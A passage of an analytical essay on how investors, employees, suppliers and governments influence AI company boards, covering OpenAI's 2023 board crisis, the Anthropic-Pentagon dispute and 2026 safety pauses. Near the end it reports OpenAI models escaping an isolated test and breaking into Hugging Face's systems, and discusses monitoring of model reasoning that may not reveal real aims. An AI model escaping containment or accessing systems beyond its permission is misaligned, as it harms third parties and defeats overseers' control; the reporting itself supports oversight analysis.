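On 17 November the other four directors dismissed Altman, saying publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They made Murati interim chief executive and gave the staff little further explanation. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. The signers included Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman.

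Microsoft had promised jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, which made their threat to resign far more believable. People who resign in protest usually risk their income, but these employees could expect to do similar work for the same chief executive at a richer company. Microsoft also supplied the computers OpenAI ran on, and Altman had once told an interviewer that losing them would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work. The directors would have known about this dependence whether or not anyone at Microsoft mentioned it.

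The employees also had money at stake. They were expecting to sell some of their shares to outside investors. The deal, which eventually closed in February 2024, valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. After the dismissal, according to the *Harvard Law Review*, investors started to pull out of the sale and considered valuing OpenAI's shares at zero.

Altman returned within five days. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Most of the new directors came from senior positions in government and the technology industry.

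### Did investors override the mission?

One interpretation is that people with a financial interest in OpenAI defeated the directors who were trying to protect its mission. One of the directors later said they had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission, which came first. Although the directors had used a lawful power, they lost to people who had no legal say in the matter but controlled the labour, money and computers the company needed. Murati's testimony supports this interpretation, because a board that puts safety first has good reason to dismiss a chief executive who misleads colleagues about a safety review.

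The other interpretation is that the directors handled the dismissal badly and lost the confidence of their staff. Murati's testimony also supports this. She said Altman had created chaos and set executives against one another, but she still wanted him to stay. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she pressed the directors to explain their decision more fully and feared that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". If someone who knew Altman's faults thought the board was making a mistake, other employees may have thought so too, and not only because of their shares.

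The witnesses had interests of their own. Murati now runs a competing company, and Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so readers can't use its verdict to judge whom to believe.

The two interpretations are compatible, since the directors may have been right about Altman and still have been foolish to dismiss him without preparing the staff or explaining themselves. Nobody can say how much of the revolt was about money without knowing whether employees with few shares were less likely to sign the letter, or whether as many would have signed if Microsoft had not offered them jobs.

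In practice, the strongest formal power of OpenAI's board depended on people outside it. In Pitkin's terms, the directors were accountable to OpenAI's employees and its largest business partner, who could demand reasons from them and force them out. Neither had a duty to consider what the public might want.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales have a theory of how companies abandon their social aims even when most of their owners share those aims. They call this amoral drift.

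Suppose a chemical company pays to clean up its waste, and a bidder who plans to stop the cleanup offers $110 for each $100 share. A shareholder with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. She would pay $10,000 to prevent the pollution, but the chance that her decision will determine whether the bid succeeds is perhaps one in 100,000. According to Hart and Zingales, she cares about the harm only to the extent that she feels responsible for it. She therefore gives the pollution a weight of about ten cents in her decision, and sells. If most of the other shareholders reason the same way, the bid succeeds even though they would have preferred to keep the cleanup.

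Directors who want to keep control can anticipate a takeover, so they stop cleaning up the waste before a bidder appears. Even without a bidder, many directors believe they have a legal duty to maximise share value.

The *Harvard Law Review* argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had protected themselves against the wrong people. Neither company had thousands of small shareholders or any prospect of a hostile bid at the time. The main threat to their missions, it argued, came from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who own shares in a company and also provide something it cannot do without.

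A young company can rarely afford to pay scarce engineers and cloud providers entirely in cash, so it also gives them shares, which change their incentives. A researcher who receives only a salary usually prefers a cautious employer, because she gains little if a risky strategy succeeds and may lose her job if it fails. Shares that could make her rich give her a reason to support that strategy. Unlike an ordinary investor, she can also help bring the company to a halt by leaving, even if the board is protected from shareholders' votes and lawsuits.

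This version of the theory assumes that employees care more about their shares than about the mission and can find other good jobs, and that the company would have trouble replacing its suppliers. It also assumes that the founders meant what they said about the mission, because otherwise the company never had a mission to drift from. The *Harvard Law Review* admits that it can only speculate about why OpenAI's board gave way. Since the theory is based largely on that one episode, it needs to be tested against other cases.

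The claim that employees and suppliers sway a board for financial reasons would be weaker if employees with valuable shares demanded safety measures that reduced their own wealth, or if a board defied its staff and suppliers without losing them. If companies that paid entirely in cash loosened their safety rules as quickly as those that paid partly in shares, competition would be a better explanation than share ownership. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 may provide another test. Employees who sell their shares will have less reason to worry about the price, so they should become more willing than their colleagues to support a costly delay.

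Listing its shares did not expose Anthropic to the original form of amoral drift, because the founders' votes and the trust's right to elect directors prevent a bidder from buying control. Employees and suppliers can still put pressure on the company.

The *Harvard Law Review* considers two remedies. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety targets, but somebody would have to measure safety, and the worst harms might appear long after employees received the shares. It could also borrow at low interest by promising lenders that their loans will convert into shares if it abandons its mission, and use the money to pay staff and suppliers in cash. However, too few investors would accept such terms to pay for an AI company's computers.

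### Who pays for OpenAI

The Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI Group shrinks when other investors buy new shares. In March 2026 OpenAI completed a $122 billion funding round that valued it at $852 billion, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. If all of that money buys new shares and the Foundation neither buys nor sells any, its stake will fall to about 22%.

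Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. Amazon and Nvidia also supply the company. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise* (2026), OpenAI extended a $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon by $100 billion over eight years. OpenAI's announcement, *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), presented the deals as a way to bring advanced AI to more people.

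Amazon will reportedly pay $35 billion of its investment only if OpenAI lists its shares or reaches AGI. Amazon has no vote on who sits on the board, but this condition gives the directors a strong reason to list the company. It could also tempt them to declare AGI too early. Inside Philanthropy reports that OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026. OpenAI might well have filed without Amazon's money, so the filing is weak evidence that Amazon influenced the board.

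OpenAI has enough cash that its board could afford to delay one model. The company was on track to spend $45 billion more than it took in during 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). It had more than $100 billion available at the end of September, according to finanzen.at's *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026), enough to continue at that rate for about two years without new investors. A long slowdown would be harder, because OpenAI has also discussed spending more than $1.4 trillion on infrastructure.

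Having more suppliers may give OpenAI's board some freedom. In 2023, Microsoft could have stopped almost all of OpenAI's work. OpenAI can now get computing power from several companies, so a dispute with one would do less damage.

### Anthropic's suppliers and its bills

Anthropic raised about $107 billion when it went public, or nearly $120 billion counting the extra shares that the banks could buy. The $107 billion included a private sale of $26 billion in shares to seven technology companies: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. Zinner notes that five of the seven already sold chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. Broadcom, for example, supplies equipment, offers loans to help Anthropic pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of shares.

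All seven bought the non-voting shares that Anthropic reserves for business partners. After the sale, Amazon, which already held such shares, owned 14.6% of Anthropic, and Google owned 13.4%. In early December, when Anthropic's market value was about $1.5 trillion, those stakes were worth roughly $220 billion and $200 billion.

The suppliers' contracts may matter more than their shares, because the contracts set the conditions under which Anthropic can draw loans and what happens if it fails to pay rent. AMD, for instance, agreed to invest up to $5 billion as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. Zinner points out that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

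Anthropic's bills put pressure on its board even if no supplier says anything. Its commitments come to roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts the figure at about $800 billion, while *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives $417 billion for future leases. On Zinner's figures, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, or nearly $18 billion a quarter. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion.

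If the safety staff wanted to hold back the next model for three months, Anthropic would still owe about $18 billion for computing during that time. It could pay, because its existing models would still earn money and it expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. But the board would have to explain to investors why so much expensive equipment was bringing in less money than planned. The directors created this pressure when they agreed to order capacity years in advance. They could reply that Anthropic would have no influence over AI if it could not build leading models.

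Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia now have investments in both OpenAI and Anthropic. These suppliers might lose little if one company slowed down and its customers moved to the other, but they could lose sales and see both investments fall if the two companies slowed down together. They therefore have a reason to tolerate caution at one company but oppose it across the industry, although this is a guess based on their interests rather than their actions.

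### A charity with one enormous asset

On 1 December 2026, the New York Times reported on the OpenAI Foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reproduces part of the article. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million. By the end of the year, it had about $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, making it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets.

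It gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it owned at the end of the year. That is far more than the $7.6 million it gave in 2024, but still tiny for a charity of its size. An American private foundation must normally pay out about 5% of its assets each year, which on $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. The rule does not apply here because the Foundation still counts as a public charity, as Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*

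The comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation has held its new stake only since October 2025 and cannot easily spend shares in a private company. Its giving has since grown. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Foundation pledged to give $1 billion within a year. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reported that by early December it had approved that amount in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. It has also promised to spend $25 billion, without saying when. The money has yet to reach much of humanity. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported that the 208 groups that shared $40.5 million in the main 2025 round were all in the United States.

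OpenAI says this arrangement makes its mission and its commercial success advance together. Taylor writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that as the company succeeds, the nonprofit's shares will be worth more and the nonprofit can spend more on philanthropy. This is true, and the money could pay for medical research that saves many lives.

But the same shares give the Foundation a reason to avoid anything that lowers OpenAI's value. If a safety delay cut that value by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $7 billion, more than 170 times what it gave away in 2025. A director who wanted to release the model could sincerely argue that humanity needed the $7 billion for medical research. The choice would then seem to be between two charitable aims rather than between profit and charity, and outsiders would find it harder to tell whether commercial pressure had influenced her.

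The mission-only rule for safety and security decisions should exclude this argument, because the Foundation is a stockholder. But a director could describe the lost medical research as a loss to the mission.

The Foundation's rights to further shares create a smaller problem, because they could give it a reason to favor risky plans. Under a contract called a warrant, the Foundation will get more equity if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, with more shares the further the price is above that level. OpenAI Group was worth about $500 billion when the restructuring closed, so a tenfold rise implies a value of at least $5 trillion. If one plan were certain to multiply the share price by eight, and another had an even chance of multiplying it by twelve or making the shares worthless, the first would have the better average result, but only the second could earn the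 Foundation shares under the warrant. The Foundation's ordinary shares give it a much stronger reason to prefer the first plan, so the warrant alone is unlikely to determine its choice.

Transformer reported that Mowshowitz had a different complaint. He thought the Foundation got too little, and that a fair deal would have given it more than half of the company. A larger stake would have provided more money for charity, but also tied the Foundation more closely to the share price.

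The Foundation could make its wealth less dependent on OpenAI Group's share price and still appoint the company's directors. If it sold half of its ordinary shares and invested the money elsewhere, it would lose $3.5 billion instead of $7 billion from a 5% fall in OpenAI Group's share price. But it would have fewer votes to protect a director from other shareholders. The Decoder reported in February 2026 that the Foundation might sell several billion dollars' worth of shares.

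Research on companies owned by foundations, which are more common in Europe, suggests that they can stay loyal to a mission and still make money. According to the *Harvard Law Review*, keeping the foundation's directors somewhat separate from the company's managers helps. The OpenAI Foundation does this poorly, since its board overlaps with the company's. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that other charities worry about the foundation's independence. Those charities may also hesitate to criticise OpenAI if they hope for a grant.

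Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor who studies nonprofits, told WTOP News that whether OpenAI's product serves humanity is as important as the Foundation's money, which people tend to focus on. A billion dollars in grants would do little to make up for releasing a dangerous model.

Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation* mentions that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. This creates a similar connection between charity and the share price. If Dario Amodei keeps his pledge, about $16 billion of his nearly $20 billion in shares will go to charity. The pledge greatly reduces what he personally gains from a higher share price, but he may still want the price to rise to benefit the causes he supports. A pledge like this doesn't require him to consult the public when choosing those causes.

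### When employees want more caution

Employees do not always push a board towards profit. Sutskever worked for OpenAI when he collected the evidence against Altman, and Anthropic's founders were OpenAI employees who left to start a company committed to safety. In July 2026, employees in the AI industry called for more careful development of the most advanced models in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Signatories who held shares in AI companies were asking for something that might make them poorer. This is some evidence against the theory of amoral drift, which predicts that owning shares makes employees favour growth.

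The letter may have helped change what executives say. In September, Dario Amodei published an essay with nearly the same title, although he had worried about the speed of AI development for years and may not have needed persuading. Anthropic's prospectus was more guarded. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

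Employees who want their company to be more cautious have a harder task than the OpenAI employees who wanted Sam Altman back. OpenAI's board could reinstate him quickly, and Microsoft was ready to hire all the employees if it refused. A board that agrees to slow down may lose customers to competitors, and no rich company has offered to hire hundreds of engineers who want to build AI more slowly. If the most cautious employees resign anyway, the company may slow down for a while, but the people who remain will be less likely to object next time.

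## How governments influence a board

A government that is an AI company's customer can put pressure on it by withholding money, much as an investor can. It can also investigate the company, block its exports, refuse visas to its engineers and forbid other businesses to deal with it. Unlike an investor, an elected government can say that voters put it in charge. It can therefore be hard to tell whether directors who give way to it are deferring to the public's representatives or letting the public down.

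In 2026 the US government used several of these powers at once against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its Claude models without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts of what the government did and how Anthropic responded.

### What a government can give or withhold

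The simplest source of influence is the government's budget. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Spread evenly, that is at most $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's $16.8 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A company can afford to lose a customer of that size, unless the customer can make others leave too.

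Regulators have a different kind of power, because a company can't replace them with friendlier ones. In late June 2026 the US Commerce Department lifted export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which cited Politico. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its public positions on AI safety and regulation could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and poor treatment in government purchasing and in visa decisions that affect its staff. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that the Pentagon was among the risks the company described to investors.

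A board can comply with a rule, lobby against it or challenge it in court. Selective enforcement is harder to fight. If immigration officials took four months to approve a researcher's visa instead of one, the directors could not prove that anyone meant to punish the company, but they might still tone down its next public statement.

Governments also affect how quickly a company can build data centres, which need land, planning permission and a connection to the electricity grid. Officials can speed up or delay all of these. When OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate data-centre project at the White House in January 2025, President Trump promised to help through emergency declarations. Anthropic has told investors that increasingly organised opposition to new data centres could make computing power harder to get. A board can look for a more welcoming state or country, or pay for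 its own power plant, but both take time. A company that has received help from officials also risks losing it by criticising them.

Foreign governments can gain influence by investing through funds they own. MGX, an investment fund backed by Abu Dhabi, was one of Stargate's first equity investors. In a July 2025 memo obtained by Wired, Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from Gulf states even though this would probably enrich dictators. He recognised that such investors could gain some soft power because the company would hope for more money from them later. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September.

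A board can refuse a state fund's money, limit the fund's stake or sell it non-voting shares. Non-voting shares would not remove the influence Amodei described, which comes from the prospect of further investment. Having many other investors would help more, because a company that can raise money elsewhere has less reason to worry about offending one fund.

### The contract Anthropic would not sign

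US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Department of War granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The department's terms allowed it to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (attacks by weapons that operate without human control).

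In autumn 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, exchanged emails and draft contract wording.

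Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. For example, an analyst may lawfully read a person's public posts but has time to study only a few people a day, whereas a model could profile nearly everyone in the country. He also argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons, given the harm a mistake could do.

The department thought a supplier should not make these decisions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the department in court, conceded that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he argued that when military missions depend on a supplier, it creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of its product (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

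Michael told the court that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. This is worrying because no commander would want to wait for Anthropic to answer the phone while a missile was on its way.

Whether Anthropic was trying to share in military command depends on how it meant to apply its limits. A company that states its limits before a sale is offering a limited product, which the buyer can refuse. If it decides case by case once the military depends on the product, it has something closer to a veto over operations. Amodei said that Anthropic had never tried to restrict its technology "in an ad hoc manner", and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Anthropic also could not have enforced that policy by technical means, because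 it could not see how the department was using Claude. But granting exceptions by telephone would have moved it closer to a veto, so Michael's concern was reasonable if he described the meeting accurately.

### The ultimatum and the ban

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

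These threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the other that the military could not do without it. Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

The next afternoon, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He allowed a six-month transition for agencies such as the Department of War, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help with it. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade every contractor, supplier and partner of the US military to do any business with Anthropic.

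Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic threatened the company far more than the loss of its own contract. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing services to the US military, and Anthropic depends on such companies for computing power and investment. Taken literally, the ban would have made them choose between Anthropic and the military. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no authority to impose the ban, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

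Agencies with no part in the dispute obeyed Trump within days. The Treasury stopped using Claude, the State Department told its staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and a nuclear security agency issued stop-work orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which would receive Anthropic's prospectus eight months later, told its staff to remove Claude from its website. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic told a court it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

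The department did not behave as if it feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, which the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use.

### Two courts, two rulings

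Anthropic sued on 9 March in two federal courts, because the department had used two different laws against it.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, on military purchasing | Section 4713 of Title 41, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
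| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, because it trains restrictions into Claude, whatever its motives |
| Did the government punish its speech? | Yes | No, the dispute was about a contract term |
| Was a hearing necessary first? | Yes | No, a chance to object afterwards was enough |
| Practical result | Overturned the government-wide ban and the ban on doing business with Anthropic | Let the department keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it |

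In California, Lin decided the case on summary judgment, without a trial. Anthropic won four of its five claims and lost only the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance". According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), she made an earlier temporary injunction permanent and refused to pause it, even briefly. Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California* noted after the ruling that the government could appeal.

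The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start, refusing in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with how the military obtained AI during a war with Iran.

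In September the same court ruled for the government by two votes to one. The Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) noted that Trump had nominated both judges in the majority, while George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, had nominated the dissenter. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depended on the company's actions, not its motives.

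The courts also disagreed about the technical danger. Lin found that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department installed it, and that the department tested each new model before using it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, noted that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training. He thought the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

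Both judges could be right about the technology. Anthropic cannot access an installed copy of Claude, but it decides how to train the next version, and testers might miss a refusal that occurs only in rare situations. However, this risk is not unique to Anthropic. The government conceded in California that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

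Katsas's reasoning could therefore apply to many suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) gives the example of a software company that can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. The government might call that company a supply chain risk because it could deny the government access. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that contractors would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". If her reading of the ruling is right, a board considering a limit on military use now has to consider the risk of that designation, even if the limit is lawful and openly stated in the contract.

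On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Varona (2026) reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that Anthropic also warned that American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

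The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case (Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

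### Who decided at Anthropic

Lin's account of the negotiations is mostly about Amodei. He wrote the emails to Michael, attended the meeting with Hegseth alongside policy head Sarah Heck, and announced Anthropic's refusal. Lin mentions no vote by Anthropic's board.

The board may still have had a part in the decision. Chief executives usually negotiate contracts, and the other directors may have approved the two limits or discussed the ultimatum before Amodei replied. He is also a director. The board could have dismissed him if it thought he was endangering the company, and it kept him in office while Anthropic sued the government.

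But the refusal is better evidence of Amodei's convictions than of the strength of Anthropic's governance. The company told the court that giving up its limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Anthropic created its unusual board to decide questions like whether that was true. Without a record of what the directors did, nobody can tell whether they would have kept the same limits under a chief executive who wanted to sign.

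Amodei argued for firm limits on the use of AI in surveillance and autonomous weapons in a January essay, and publicly explained his refusal in a February statement. Mansbridge would recognise this as accountability through explanation, though it went only one way. An American who wanted Claude to guide weapons could read Amodei's reasons but had no way to make him reconsider.

### What Anthropic's rivals did

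OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. Amodei wrote in an internal memo, which The Information later published, that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater", and that much of what they said about it was lies. He was criticising a competitor that had just replaced his company, so his account is not a reliable guide to the deal's terms.

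On 9 January, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract his department signs for AI services. A company that signed such a contract afterwards presumably accepted the clause, even if it also negotiated safeguards. OpenAI could argue that it can do more to prevent misuse as a supplier than as a critic, and that if it refused, someone less careful would do the work.

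Anthropic's refusal drew public attention to the government's use of AI for surveillance and weapons, but could not by itself stop it. The refusal could prevent the use of Claude for these purposes, but the department could look for another supplier. The limits would have protected people better if all the leading companies had insisted on them. Each company's board could adopt the same limits independently, though an agreement to refuse the department's terms might break competition law.

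A group of employees at Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, acting in their personal capacities. The companies' business decisions are therefore weak evidence of what everyone there thought.

### Obeying the law, yielding to pressure and sharing an aim

A company may do what a government wants because it already agrees, because it fears the consequences of refusing, or because the law requires it. Anthropic has probably done so for all three reasons. It sold Claude to defence and intelligence agencies before anyone threatened it, and Amodei's writings suggest that he wants democracies to have capable AI for their defence. It later dropped most of its restrictions after the department demanded it, which looks more like yielding, although Anthropic may also have decided that some were unnecessary. And it must obey the D.C. Circuit's ruling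 while that ruling stands.

None of this amounts to capture, since Anthropic kept its last two restrictions despite a threat from the president, then sued his administration. The government's later interest in Mythos suggests that it also needed something from Anthropic, which gave the company some room to resist.

A director who shares a government's aim can be hard to distinguish from one the government has captured. Paul Nakasone, an OpenAI director and former head of the National Security Agency, might vote for a defence contract because he thinks it will save lives. A director who had never worked for the government might do so for the same reason. Their agreement with the government would be worrying if they stopped asking what else the contract allowed.

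Favours may influence a board more effectively than threats. Anthropic could fight Hegseth's ultimatum in public and in court. If officials had instead offered to speed up permits for its data centres, the directors could have accepted without feeling that they had given in. A court would have had nothing to review, and the directors might then have been reluctant to lose the officials' goodwill.

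### Whose interests a government represents

When Hegseth banned Anthropic, he wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Amodei had already admitted that nobody elected him. Because Americans had elected Trump, his administration had a far better claim to be authorised to speak for them than Anthropic's board did. It was also accountable to them through elections, Congress and the courts.

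If Congress required AI suppliers to accept all lawful military uses, a board could obey out of respect for democracy. Calling that capture just because the law helped the armed forces would be unfair. But Congress had passed no such law when Hegseth gave his ultimatum. His department was a customer asking for new contract terms. Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier, but found that the penalties went well beyond that.

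Winning an election does not give officials the right to punish companies for lawful criticism. Katsas did not think they had done so, and the full D.C. Circuit may yet have to decide whether he was right. If Lin was right about the officials' motives, the administration's aims conflicted with the interests of its own citizens, who benefit from hearing companies' warnings that a technology is unsafe, even if they end up siding with the military.

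A contract may also outlast the administration that signed it. Someone who trusts Trump with Claude may not trust his successor, and the clause Hegseth wanted would cover any use that was lawful when it occurred. Congress could widen the government's surveillance powers after the company had given up its own limit on surveillance. Voters could try to replace the members who supported the change, but in the meantime Hegseth's department could use the model in ways neither side had discussed.

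People outside the United States had almost no place in the argument. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected only Americans, and its terms already allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. Its limit on autonomous weapons mattered more to foreigners, because the United States does most of its fighting abroad.

Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026) reported that the military said humans still made the final decisions in that war. An Iranian family living near a possible target had a strong interest in whether that remained true, but could not vote for the president who commanded the forces or for the members of Congress who could limit them. The family also had no say in Anthropic's limit on weapons, though in this case the limit served the family's interests.

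## What boards did when safety cost money

The substantive test is easiest to apply when acting in the public's interest costs the company money. A board gives up nothing by publishing a safety policy when no release is at stake, but if it holds back a finished model, the company loses sales while still paying for its computers, and a competitor may take its customers. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all delayed work or releases and gave safety as a reason. Anthropic also withdrew a promise to stop if it could not make its models safe enough.

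It is easier to see that a company was careful than to find out whether its board influenced those decisions. A company with no public mission might have made the same decisions to avoid lawsuits or embarrassment.

### OpenAI's August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman called this OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call. OpenAI then found signs that Astra, an unreleased model, might be dangerously good at hacking. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

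Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the part of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The company was delaying its largest planned training run for longer because it wanted more evidence that its models would behave as intended. Other research continued, some of it under new controls.

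OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. It was on track to spend about $1.7 billion more than it took in every two weeks, so even a short delay to a new source of revenue could be expensive. Its new monitoring may cost more in the long run. OpenAI estimated that for every 100 chips running a monitored model, it needed the equivalent of roughly 20 more to watch for dangerous behaviour.

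If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It makes sense to give employees this power, because nobody could assemble a board in half an hour. The directors would need to approve such a rule, check that staff follow it, and ask how much the monitors can detect. Fortune (2026) pointed out that a model's written reasoning, which the monitors read, does not always reveal its real aims.

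OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, the company said that it had put new safety and security requirements in place and that Astra had behaved much better than its predecessor in tests. But the run was for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI did not say what evidence about those versions had satisfied it. Although outsiders can confirm that the company waited, they therefore can't confirm that it got the evidence it was waiting for.

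Any company whose software had broken into a stranger's computers would have legal and commercial reasons to stop and fix the problem. The hold on the largest run is better evidence of caution, because that run had not yet hurt anyone. Even so, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a second break-in could have spoiled the sale. Altman's explanation was that OpenAI had always said it would act if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its safety work.

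### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the critical level. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it two days later, but limited its advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, with plans to extend them to more people who defend computer systems.

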